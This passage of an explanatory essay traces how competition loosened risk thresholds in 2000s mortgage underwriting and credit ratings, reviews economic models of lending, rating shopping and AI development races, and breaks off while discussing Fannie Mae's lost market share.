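# How competitive pressure erodes safety thresholds in automated decision systems: the mortgage record of the 2000s and its lessons for frontier AI

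## How software came to set the risk limits in mortgage lending

A safety threshold is a stated limit, such as a lender's minimum credit score, that a case must meet before a system or the firm that owns it may approve the case. In American housing finance during the 1990s and 2000s, software and statistical models took over applying such limits to decide which households could borrow and which securities built from their mortgages counted as safe. Lenders, banks and rating agencies loosened many of the limits while they competed for business. House prices peaked in 2006 and then fell, and borrowers defaulted in numbers that the models had not predicted. Economists still disagree about how much competition contributed to the loosening and how much of the damage the looser limits caused.

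### From knockout rules to scorecards

Before 1990, a human underwriter judged a mortgage application against a short list of maximums. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen call these knockout rules in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. The two most important limits were on the loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios. The loan-to-value ratio divides the loan by the value of the house, so a lender with a low ratio is more likely to recover its money from a sale if prices fall. The debt-to-income ratio divides the borrower's monthly debt payments by monthly income. In marginal cases, the underwriter had to guess at trade-offs, such as whether a large down payment made up for heavy debts. Few mortgages default, so no single underwriter saw enough defaults to learn the right trade-off.

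Programmers first tried to code the underwriters' own reasoning. The resulting programs were fast and consistent, but they copied the underwriters' mistakes along with their skill. The approach that lasted was statistical. Analysts used the records of thousands of old loans to estimate which features were associated with default, then turned the estimates into a scorecard. The most useful new input was the credit score, which summarizes a person's borrowing record. The Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the modern version of the standard score, FICO, in 1989. Borrowers with scores under 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as borrowers with scores above 660. Debt-to-income ratios predicted rather little once the model included the other features.

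The 18-fold figure came from Freddie Mac, a company that the federal government created, like its competitor Fannie Mae, to buy mortgages from lenders. The two companies keep some of the loans and bundle others into securities whose payments they guarantee for a fee. Many lenders followed the companies' rules even for loans they meant to keep. In 1995 both companies released automated underwriting systems, software that takes a loan application and returns a recommendation. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector returned either "accept", in which case the company would buy the loan without further analysis, or "caution", in which case a human had to review it. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated the old manual rules, while Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start. Manual guidelines usually capped the debt-to-income ratio at 36 percent, but Loan Prospector accepted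 some borrowers with ratios as high as 72 percent, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). In the early years those borrowers generally had strong credit, large down payments or ample savings to offset the debt. About two-thirds of American mortgages made in 2023 still went through one of the two companies' systems.

### One loan's path to the investor

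An imaginary applicant in 2006 wants a $180,000 loan to buy a $200,000 house, a loan-to-value ratio of 90 percent. She earns $5,000 a month and would owe $2,525 of it for the mortgage, property tax, insurance and a car loan, a debt-to-income ratio of 50.5 percent. Her credit score is 640, and her savings would cover two months of payments.

Nobody outside Freddie Mac could read the rules in its software, but an earlier one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet, gives an idea of the calculation. The underwriter added up risk units, and a loan met the standard if the total was 15 or less. Under the values that Foote and colleagues reprint, the applicant gets 17 units for her credit score, 18 for her debts, and zero for her loan-to-value ratio, her savings, and her choice of a fixed interest rate. Her total of 35 is far too high. A credit score above 790 would have counted as minus 16 and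 reduced her total to 2. Unlike a knockout rule, which rejects an application on a single factor, the scorecard let a high credit score offset heavy debts.

Her lender can still sell the loan to somebody else. The lender's own guidelines might require a credit score of at least 620, a loan-to-value ratio of at most 90 percent, a debt-to-income ratio of at most 45 percent, and full documentation, meaning tax returns and bank statements that prove her income. With a low-documentation loan, the lender does not fully verify the income or assets that the borrower states. The industry calls loans to people with poor credit histories subprime. Alt-A loans generally go to people with good scores but have some other weakness, often missing documents.

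If the lender approves her, it sells the loan to a securitizer, often an investment bank, which pools it with thousands of others. The securitizer sets its threshold partly by contract. The lender warrants certain facts about the loans and must buy back any loan for which they prove false, but it can keep that promise only if it has enough capital. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows a pool of 3,949 loans that the subprime lender New Century made in 2006. New Century filed for bankruptcy protection in April 2007, and by that August it had bought back one of the loans.

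The securitizer then pays a rating agency to grade the security. The agency sets how much protection against loss a security needs to earn each grade, the highest of which is AAA. Investors often use the grade alone as their threshold. A pension fund may forbid its manager to buy anything below investment grade (roughly BBB and up), and regulators held insured banks to the same line. Nobody at this end of the chain looks at the applicant's pay slips. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's account, investors' managers stopped checking the securitizers, which gave the securitizers less reason to check the lenders, and the rating agencies' opinion became the only constraint left on lending standards.

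### How a pool becomes safe and unsafe slices

Securitization means pooling loans and selling investors claims on the payments. The claims are divided into slices ranked by seniority. Borrowers' payments go to the most senior slice first and then to each slice below it, while losses fall on the most junior slice first and then move up. *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the national panel that investigated the crisis, uses a simple pool with four slices. The table below assumes the pool is worth $100 million. The staff calculated only the case of a 4 percent loss, and the other two columns extend the arithmetic.

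| Slice | Size | Credit enhancement | Pool loses 4% | Pool loses 6% | Pool loses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $92 million | 8% | no loss | no loss | loses 2% |
| AA | $3 million | 5% | no loss | loses 33% | loses everything |
| BBB | $4 million | 1% | loses 75% | loses everything | loses everything |
| Residual (unrated) | $1 million | 0% | loses everything | loses everything | loses everything |

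Credit enhancement is the layer of losses that others must absorb before a given security loses money. The agency derives it from a forecast. It estimates a probability distribution for the pool's total loss L, takes the default probability p that belongs to a grade, and finds the level of enhancement CE at which

P(L > CE) = p.

A better grade has a smaller p and so needs a larger CE. The grade therefore depends on the far tail of a forecast distribution, where there are the fewest historical examples.

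Subprime pools had more protection against losses than the example. In the New Century pool, which Goldman Sachs arranged, the slices below AAA made up 20.65 percent of the pool, and the lowest investment-grade slice had 3.10 percent beneath it. Borrowers also paid more interest than investors received, and the surplus could absorb further losses. In 2007 Ashcraft and Schuermann applied a bank's projection method to the pool's early defaults and projected lifetime losses of 8.58 percent, or about 17 percent on harsher assumptions. Ignoring the surplus interest, losses of 8.58 percent would wipe out every slice rated A-minus or lower. The AAA holders would lose nothing in either case. Securitizers also combined the BBB slices of many pools into a new pool, called a collateralized debt obligation, divided it the same way, and sold its top slice as AAA too.

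### Five ways a threshold loosens

The imaginary applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 50.5 percent, above her lender's limit of 45 percent. Her loan can still reach an investor in five ways.

The lender can raise the limit in its guidelines to 55 percent, and she then passes. A rating agency can likewise loosen its standard for the pool by cutting the credit enhancement it requires for a AAA rating from 8 percent to 6. Loans of the period moved in this direction. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), the median subprime purchase loan in private securities had a combined loan-to-value ratio, counting second mortgages, of 90 percent in 2003. By 2005 the median was 100 percent, which left the buyer with no equity in the house.

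The limit can also stay the same while exceptions multiply. An exception, also called a waiver or override, is an approval of a case that fails the threshold. An underwriter may approve an applicant who fails it because the applicant has held one job for fifteen years, and that may be good judgment. The limit still describes the lender's practice if two loans in a hundred are exceptions, but not if thirty are, even though the written guidelines are unchanged. Goldman Sachs told investors in the prospectus for the New Century pool that it expected exceptions to make up "a substantial portion" of the loans.

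A loan can also pass because someone falsifies the inputs. If the applicant, or a broker who earns a commission on the loan, reports her income as $5,700 instead of $5,000, her debt-to-income ratio drops to 44.3 percent and the software accepts her, with no change to the limit or the software. An inflated appraisal lowers the loan-to-value ratio in the same way, and a pool of such loans looks safer to the rating agency than it is. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting*, a 2006 blog post, warned that wrong data, whether from fraud or skipped checks, made the systems' recommendations invalid. Later delinquency figures fit the warning. Among loans with credit scores above 660 and loan-to-value ratios below 90 percent, roughly 5 percent of those in the group that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mostly bought were seriously delinquent at the end of 2009. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff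 found a rate of nearly 30 percent among loans with the same two features in subprime and Alt-A securities. False entries are only one possible reason for the gap, since the loans could also differ in location, interest terms and documentation, but credit scores and loan-to-value ratios clearly missed a good deal of the risk.

A risk threshold can loosen without anyone changing it. Suppose a lender replaces its debt limit with a scorecard that accepts any borrower whose predicted chance of default is below 5 percent. The analysts built the scorecard from loans with verified incomes, made while prices were rising, but the lender now uses it on unverified incomes in a flat market. An applicant whose real chance of default is 12 percent could be scored at 4 percent and accepted. This is model drift, in which the cases a model scores move away from its assumptions while its output keeps the same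 label. Rating models can drift in the same way. In the data behind the agencies' models, aggressive lending was only weakly linked to losses, and Ashcraft and Schuermann argue that lenders could exploit this by making riskier loans for which the models required too little extra protection. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already warned them about using scoring models on products and customers the models weren't designed for, and about excessive overrides, in a bulletin announced in OCC (1997). Federal regulators rescinded that bulletin in April 2026 when they replaced their guidance on model risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

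Finally, an applicant or a securitizer can go to a firm with a looser limit. The applicant takes her refused application to a lender with a 55 percent limit. A securitizer that finds one rating agency requires 8 percent and another requires 6 hires the second, and sells $94 million of AAA securities from the pool instead of $92 million. This is called rating shopping, and no agency changes its view. If an agency loosens its judgment to win or keep the business, the practice is called rating catering, and the agency has changed its limit or made an exception. Shopping is hard to spot from inside any one firm, because every firm can truthfully report that its limits have not changed. Between 2003 and 2006, the share of new mortgages that went into securities without a federal guarantee rose from no more than 12 percent to 38 percent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff.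 Firms other than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac thus set the limits for a growing part of the market.

### Erosion and recalibration

Loosening a limit may improve it. Erosion is the loosening of a threshold, on paper or in practice, that lets through more risk than its owner acknowledges or has evidence to accept. Recalibration is loosening or tightening a threshold when evidence about risk supports the change.

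Freddie Mac's early use of its scorecard is one of the clearest cases of recalibration in the mortgage record. In the mid-1990s the company bought about 1,000 loans from a large lender and doubted their quality. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half. Over the next three years, the loans the worksheet had rejected went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those it had accepted, while the loans the underwriters had rejected did about as well as those they had approved. The company later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on these loans. The 1995 version accepted 45 percent of them, and that group fell 90 days behind at about a fifth of the average rate. The 2000 version accepted 87 percent, and that group fell behind at 0.7 times the average rate, which was still better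 than the half the underwriters had approved. Foote and colleagues write that the company widened its limits as its confidence in the tool grew, and these results supported that confidence. But all the loans came from one lender in one period, so the test could not show whether the same limits would be safe in the market of 2006.

The best evidence that a lender had good reason to raise its debt limit from 45 to 55 percent is a record from before the change, with data on how loans between those two figures had performed and a forecast of how the new ones would do. Later evidence would be that the lender tracked the new loans separately and lowered the limit if they did worse than forecast. Bank supervisors ask for something close to this. The FDIC (2024), the federal insurer of bank deposits, wants banks to validate each scoring model regularly, review how overrides perform, and act when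 a model deteriorates. If the only stated reason for the change is that a competitor already approves such loans, that suggests erosion but does not prove it, since a competitor's success with a kind of loan is also a fair reason to look at the data.

Default rates alone are limited evidence of whether a loan or a rating was sound. Borrowers usually default when they owe more than the house is worth and also lose income, so a fall in house prices will lead to defaults on some loans that were sensible when the lender made them. The loans of 2006 had weaker terms than those of 2001 and also met falling prices, and the research that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff reviewed found that both contributed to defaults. Default rates are even harder to interpret for highly rated securities. About seven in 10,000 investment-grade borrowers or securities default in a year, and Ashcraft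 and Schuermann ask what anyone could conclude from a year with three, or with eleven. With so few defaults, it is hard to distinguish a bad rating from bad luck. Comparisons of similar loans on either side of a limit, and documents from the time of the decision, are stronger evidence.

AI companies now write related limits, called deployment thresholds. Each is a capability level at which a company's published policy requires safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it internally. For example, if tests found that a model could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, the policy might require strong protection against misuse before any customer got access.

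### The mortgage losses

By early 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Household wealth had fallen by about $11 trillion by the report's estimate, which covers much more than bad mortgages. In the third quarter of 2009, more than 40 percent of subprime adjustable-rate loans were seriously delinquent, compared with about 5 percent of prime fixed-rate loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages when the government took control of them in September 2008.

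Investors in privately issued mortgage securities lost under $350 billion through 2013, or about 6.5 percent of the securities' value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. AAA securities lost 2.3 percent on average. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) conclude that the rating agencies misrated AAA securities only modestly, and they doubt that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis. Still, 2.3 percent is a high loss for that grade. Moody's put the five-year default rate of its top-rated borrowers at 0.078 percent, and the loss rate would usually be lower still because investors seldom lose everything in a default.

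## What economic models predict about competition and risk limits

Economists have modeled lenders, rating agencies and AI developers to work out when a firm gains by loosening a risk limit. Competition lowers standards in most of these models and raises them in a few. The direction depends on who bears the losses, what customers can see, and how much a firm gains by being slightly less careful than its rivals. The models can show only that a mechanism is possible, so data from real markets are needed to show that it mattered.

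### Lending standards

*Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models a market in which each bank has private information about only some borrowers. An unfamiliar applicant may be new to the market or a bad risk whom another bank has already refused. The bank can screen such applicants, for instance by requiring collateral that a bad borrower would not want to put up, or it can lend without requiring it and win customers from stricter banks.

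Whether a bank screens applicants it doesn't know depends on how many of them are new to the market. Suppose the bank breaks even when 20 percent of these applicants are bad risks. A rival has already refused 100 of them, of whom 80 are bad risks. Another 100 are new to the market, and 10 of those are bad risks. Together, 45 percent are bad risks, so the bank would lose money by lending to everyone. In a boom, 900 new applicants arrive instead of 100, still with one bad risk in ten. Now only 170 of the 1,000 applicants, or 17 percent, are bad risks, and the bank can stop screening. Once its competitors have stopped, it loses good customers if it keeps screening. When the boom ends and fewer new applicants arrive, the refused ones again make up a large part of the pool and screening returns.

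In this model, looser standards leave banks with worse loans and lower profits, but the economy gets more credit. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that looser standards also come with a larger total surplus for banks and borrowers together, and a greater risk of financial instability. So the loosening isn't simply a mistake. Each bank knows its pool has got worse but lends anyway because it would otherwise lose the business. They also find that standards may fall as banks' information becomes more similar. A credit score that every lender can buy probably has this effect, so the spread of scoring in the 1990s may have pushed lenders toward looser standards.

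A second line of theory starts from what a bank's owners lose if it fails. They lose its charter, which is worth the present value of the profits the bank expects from staying in business. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition reduced the value of bank charters and that banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. Fixed-price deposit insurance matters to the argument because insured depositors have no reason to demand higher interest from a reckless bank.

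A hypothetical bank has $4 million of its owners' capital and a charter worth $10 million. It can switch to a risky portfolio that earns an extra $9 million half the time and bankrupts the bank the other half. The expected gain is $4.5 million and the expected loss is half of $14 million, or $7 million, so the bank stays cautious. If new competitors cut its future profits and the charter's value falls to $3 million, the expected loss drops to $3.5 million and the same gamble becomes worth taking. This could explain why deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and serious problems appeared only in the early 1980s, a puzzle raised in Keeley (1988, working-paper version). Many subprime lenders took no insured deposits, but a lender that sells its loans is in a similar position as long as buyers pay nearly the same price for carefully and carelessly made loans.

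Boyd and De Nicolo (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reversed the prediction by letting borrowers choose how much risk to take. In their model, banks compete for loans as well as deposits, so competition lowers the interest rate that borrowers pay, and borrowers who owe less take fewer risks. Suppose a firm borrows $100 and can pick a safe project that returns $120 or a risky one that returns $134 half the time and nothing otherwise. If a competitive bank charges 4 percent, the firm keeps $16 from the safe project and an average of $15 from the risky one, so it picks the safe project. If a bank with no rivals charges 12 percent, the firm keeps $8 from the safe project and an average of $11 from the risky one, so it picks the risky project and the bank holds a riskier loan.

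Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) pointed out that lower rates also weaken banks by shrinking the income from repaid loans, which banks use to absorb losses. Which effect is larger depends on how competitive the market already is. The assumption that borrowers choose how much risk to take fits business loans better than mortgages, because a firm can choose a riskier project after it gets the money, while a household has usually committed itself to a particular house. Still, a lower rate reduces the monthly payment, which makes default less likely whatever the borrower chooses.

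### Shopping among honest raters

A rating agency doesn't own the securities it grades, so a default doesn't threaten its charter or loan book as it would a bank's. Models of ratings focus instead on who pays for a rating and who gets to see it. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) ask why ratings became inflated only in the years before the crisis, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the assets being rated. In their model, each agency honestly makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but published ratings are biased because the issuer picks which forecast to publish.

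A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Two agencies estimate the quality of the same pool, and their errors X and Y are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The issuer publishes the more favorable estimate. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them, so the expected error in the published rating is

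E[max(X, Y)] = E[(X + Y)/2] + E|X − Y|/2 = 0 + σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

The average of the two errors has a mean of zero. The difference X − Y is normal with a standard deviation of σ√2, and its mean absolute value is 2σ/√π, which gives the second term. With three agencies, the expected bias is 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ.

The table applies this to a pool that really needs 8 percent credit enhancement for a AAA grade. The issuer publishes the lowest requirement it can find.

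| Agencies consulted | Expected bias | Average requirement if σ is 1 percentage point | Average requirement if σ is 2 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 7.44% | 6.87% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 7.15% | 6.31% |

The bias grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree. Complexity matters because it increases disagreement. When all the agencies reach nearly the same figure, an issuer gains little from consulting several. On a $100 million pool that is hard to rate, an issuer with three agencies to choose from can sell an average of $93.69 million of AAA securities instead of $92 million. Each agency could show that its estimates are right on average if it included the deals it lost. Its estimates for the deals it won tend to be too optimistic, and an agency that checked only those deals would find the bias.

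Real agencies worked from much the same historical data, so their errors were probably not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bias from shopping between two agencies drops to 0.25σ. But shopping does less harm in this case only because the agencies tend to make the same errors, which also means that a second rating adds little information.

Competition could have made ratings better if investors had seen all of them, because the average of two independent estimates has no bias and a standard deviation of only 0.71σ. An investor who knew only that the issuer had consulted two agencies could still have corrected the published figure by subtracting 0.56σ. But investors could not see which agencies an issuer had consulted. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged in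 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

### Raters who bend, and investors who trust them

Bolton and colleagues let the agency misstate its own opinion, so their model covers rating catering as well as shopping. Half of all investments are good and never default, while the bad ones default with probability p. The agency sets its fee, then receives a private signal that is right with probability e. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency loses reputation worth ρ. Sophisticated investors discount an inflated rating, but others take ratings at face value, like a pension fund manager whose pay depends little on investment results.

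Consider an agency with a bad signal. An honest report earns it nothing, because the issuer won't buy it. If the agency calls the investment good, it collects the fee and runs a risk of default equal to e × p. So it inflates the rating when

fee > e × p × ρ.

If e is 0.8, p is 25 percent and the reputation loss is $10 million, inflating a rating has an expected cost of $2 million, so a $1 million fee doesn't justify it. In a boom, rising prices might cut p to 10 percent. The expected cost then falls to $0.8 million, and the same fee is enough to justify inflating the rating. A boom also brings in more trusting investors, which raises what an issuer will pay for a good rating. The model therefore predicts the most ratings inflation at the top of the market, when defaults are rare and ratings look most reliable.

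In this model, trusting investors tempt an agency to inflate its ratings in the same way whether or not it has a rival. A second agency lets the issuer shop for a better rating. For a broad range of parameter values, two agencies serve the market worse than one, even though two ratings could carry more information. In a two-period version, where reputation comes from the agency's own future business, a single agency does better for all parameter values. Competition does harm here mostly through shopping, so evidence that an agency loosened its own judgment would not by itself show that a rival was the reason.

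Large and repeat issuers get more inflated ratings in the model, because an agency has more to lose by refusing them. Such customers were important in the subprime market. In a sample of deals that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the business. Bolton and colleagues also find that if issuers must pay up front whatever the rating, an agency gains nothing by inflating it, but issuers can still shop for ratings unless the law also requires them to disclose every rating they requested. Up-front payment also gives an agency less reason to invest in an accurate rating model, because it gets paid either way.

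### Races to build advanced AI

Models of AI development add a disaster that all the competitors would suffer. The starting point was *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

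Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.2, and e measures the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2, for a payoff of about s − 0.2. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader therefore avoids being overtaken only if s is at most 0.2/e. When e is 0.5, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.4, and the probability of disaster at that level is 60 percent. When e is 1, the limit falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 80 percent. If the lead doubles to 0.4 while e is 0.5, the probability falls to 20 percent. The danger is greatest in close races between bitter rivals. It can also rise with more teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and with better information about each team's capability.

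Each team in that model decides once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. The paper's "safety threshold" is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm is above the threshold, and it becomes more likely the further above the threshold that firm gets. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

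The outcome depends on λ, a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onward:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind the authors study keeps them at the threshold for good.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing means that the firms move forward together at the speed of the threshold.
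- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The paper works through a case with λ at 0.9. If its rival never slows, a firm slightly ahead gets a total payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit rate by slowing to the speed of the threshold until the rival draws level, and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. If each firm expects the other to hold back when they are level, both do better by pacing. One pair of firms can therefore race while another pair with the same technology and the same danger paces, because they expect different things of each other. A leader that is already far above the threshold loses too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so it keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

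Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a delay. A firm that abandons pacing can use the delay to build a lead that it keeps after the rival notices. When λ is in the middle range and the maximum danger is low enough, pacing survives only if the delay is short. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each firm decides only once, so a follower uses the information to judge how much safety it must give up to win. When firms can react to each other, they can also use the information to respond if a rival abandons pacing, which gives each firm a reason not to do so.

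Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how much competition adds to the danger, so Gan (2026) uses illustrative values in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance at a commercial prize.

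Gan calculates how much cumulative risk an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For N competing labs the figure is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a month must remove about 8.3 percent. If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, the figure is just r, or 0.25 percent, because one of the labs will win the prize in any case.

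| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under one common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model's result is the comparison with the other rows, and it is sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The common rule also leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power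 for research, which is close to a halt. The labs' payoffs in the model leave out what customers gain from better AI in the meantime, so 69 months isn't necessarily the best pace for society.

In these figures, adding labs increases the danger partly because of how the model divides the hazard. In the main version, each lab carries an equal share of a fixed total, so when another lab joins, the existing labs each take into account less of the danger they create. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount, labs may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rose in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related conclusion in a different way. By Gan's account, they find that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

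Better safety research reduces risk less than expected because labs respond by moving faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs keep their old pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Freddie Mac similarly widened its limits as its confidence in its scorecard grew.

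### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a simple version of such a race for money. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player with more steps won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

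On average, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the 60 and 90 percent groups would differ and that Unsafe choices would be linked to a player's general taste for risk, but they found neither effect.

The payoffs may explain why a higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99 units. The first Unsafe choice is by far the most profitable, and both players have the same incentive to make it.

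The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The best-supported result is that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round, depending on the specification. Falling behind may well make people less careful, but the experiment's evidence for this is much weaker. Among pairs in which both had just played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048 in one specification and 0.113 in another. In a simpler specification, the relationship is reversed. The estimates also imply that a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent was more likely to choose Unsafe again when further ahead.

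Every player in the experiment had a rival and could win the same prize, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not measure whether competition itself made people less safe. That would have required a group that played alone or for a smaller prize. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared disaster in the theoretical models. The researchers also added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. About two-thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with fewer than a quarter of the 60 percent group, although the statistical analysis adjusts for nationality.

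### What makes competition raise standards

Competition usually improves a product when the buyer can judge it and suffers if it is bad. In an earlier model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, from 2007, banks recommend their own financial products to uninformed investors, and competition makes the banks more honest because each needs to set itself apart from the others. Their ratings model has a different result, partly because the issuer chooses the agency and the investor bears the loss. Mortgage lending has the same problem at its first step, because the applicant who picks the lender wants the looser limit, while the investor who would want the stricter one takes no part in the choice. If investors picked the rating agency and saw every rating, competition could raise standards.

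Reputation can replace direct inspection only if failures come soon and often enough for people to notice. In the ratings model's inequality, the agency's expected loss depends on p, the probability that a bad investment defaults. Defaults on highly rated securities are rare, so an agency that loosens its standards can collect fees for years before anyone sees the result. As Bolton and colleagues summarize it, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2008) found that even an agency with no competitors may build a reputation by rating accurately and then exploit it by selling inflated ratings. The temptation was greater in their model when more of the agency's business came from complex products.

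Liability works more directly, by making the firm that took the risk bear the loss. Suppose a lender earns $4,000 by selling a loan on which the buyer's expected loss is $9,000. If the lender must cover that loss, it won't make the loan. But if it has only enough capital to cover a third of the loss, its expected cost is $3,000, and it will make the loan. Liability deters a firm from taking risks only up to the amount the firm can pay, and in Keeley's account competition leads banks to hold less capital.

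In the AI models, firms also act more cautiously when they take more of the harm they cause into account. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses. In one of Gan's calculations, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent when each lab, still competing for the prize, counts all of the danger its research adds to the industry instead of a third of it. That danger includes only what the labs themselves stand to lose, however, and a court could hardly collect damages after the kind of catastrophe the model describes.

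The value of a small lead matters as much as who bears the losses. A bank with a slightly stricter limit may lose a few customers, while a lab that finishes slightly late may lose most of the market. In Gan's model of three racing labs, halving the contest's sensitivity to finish dates lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it leads the labs to put all the computing power the model allows into research and raises the probability to 81 percent.

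## What internal documents show about lenders and Fannie Mae

In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, a bank can see that its borrowers have become riskier but lends anyway because it would otherwise lose the business. Internal documents from Fannie Mae and several lenders make it possible to check whether executives reasoned this way. The documents are good evidence of what people knew, what they wanted and in what order they acted, but poor evidence of how common such reasoning was or how many bad loans resulted from it. Investigators and plaintiffs chose most of the published documents from much larger collections, usually to make a case.

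### Fannie Mae's choice in 2005

Fannie Mae lost a large part of its market in the mid-2000s as Wall Street firms bought loans and issued the securities themselves. Daniel Mudd, who ran the company from December 2004 to September 2008, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Written Statement of Daniel H. Mudd* (2010) that its share fell from about 40 percent to nearly 20 percent. In an interview two weeks earlier, summarized in Morain's *Memorandum for the Record* (2010), Mudd recalled a drop from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's 2011 report, says that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together bought 57 percent of all mortgages sold in 2003, 42 percent in 2004 and 37 percent in 2006. The three sets of figures are probably based on different definitions of the market, but each shows the share falling by a third or more.

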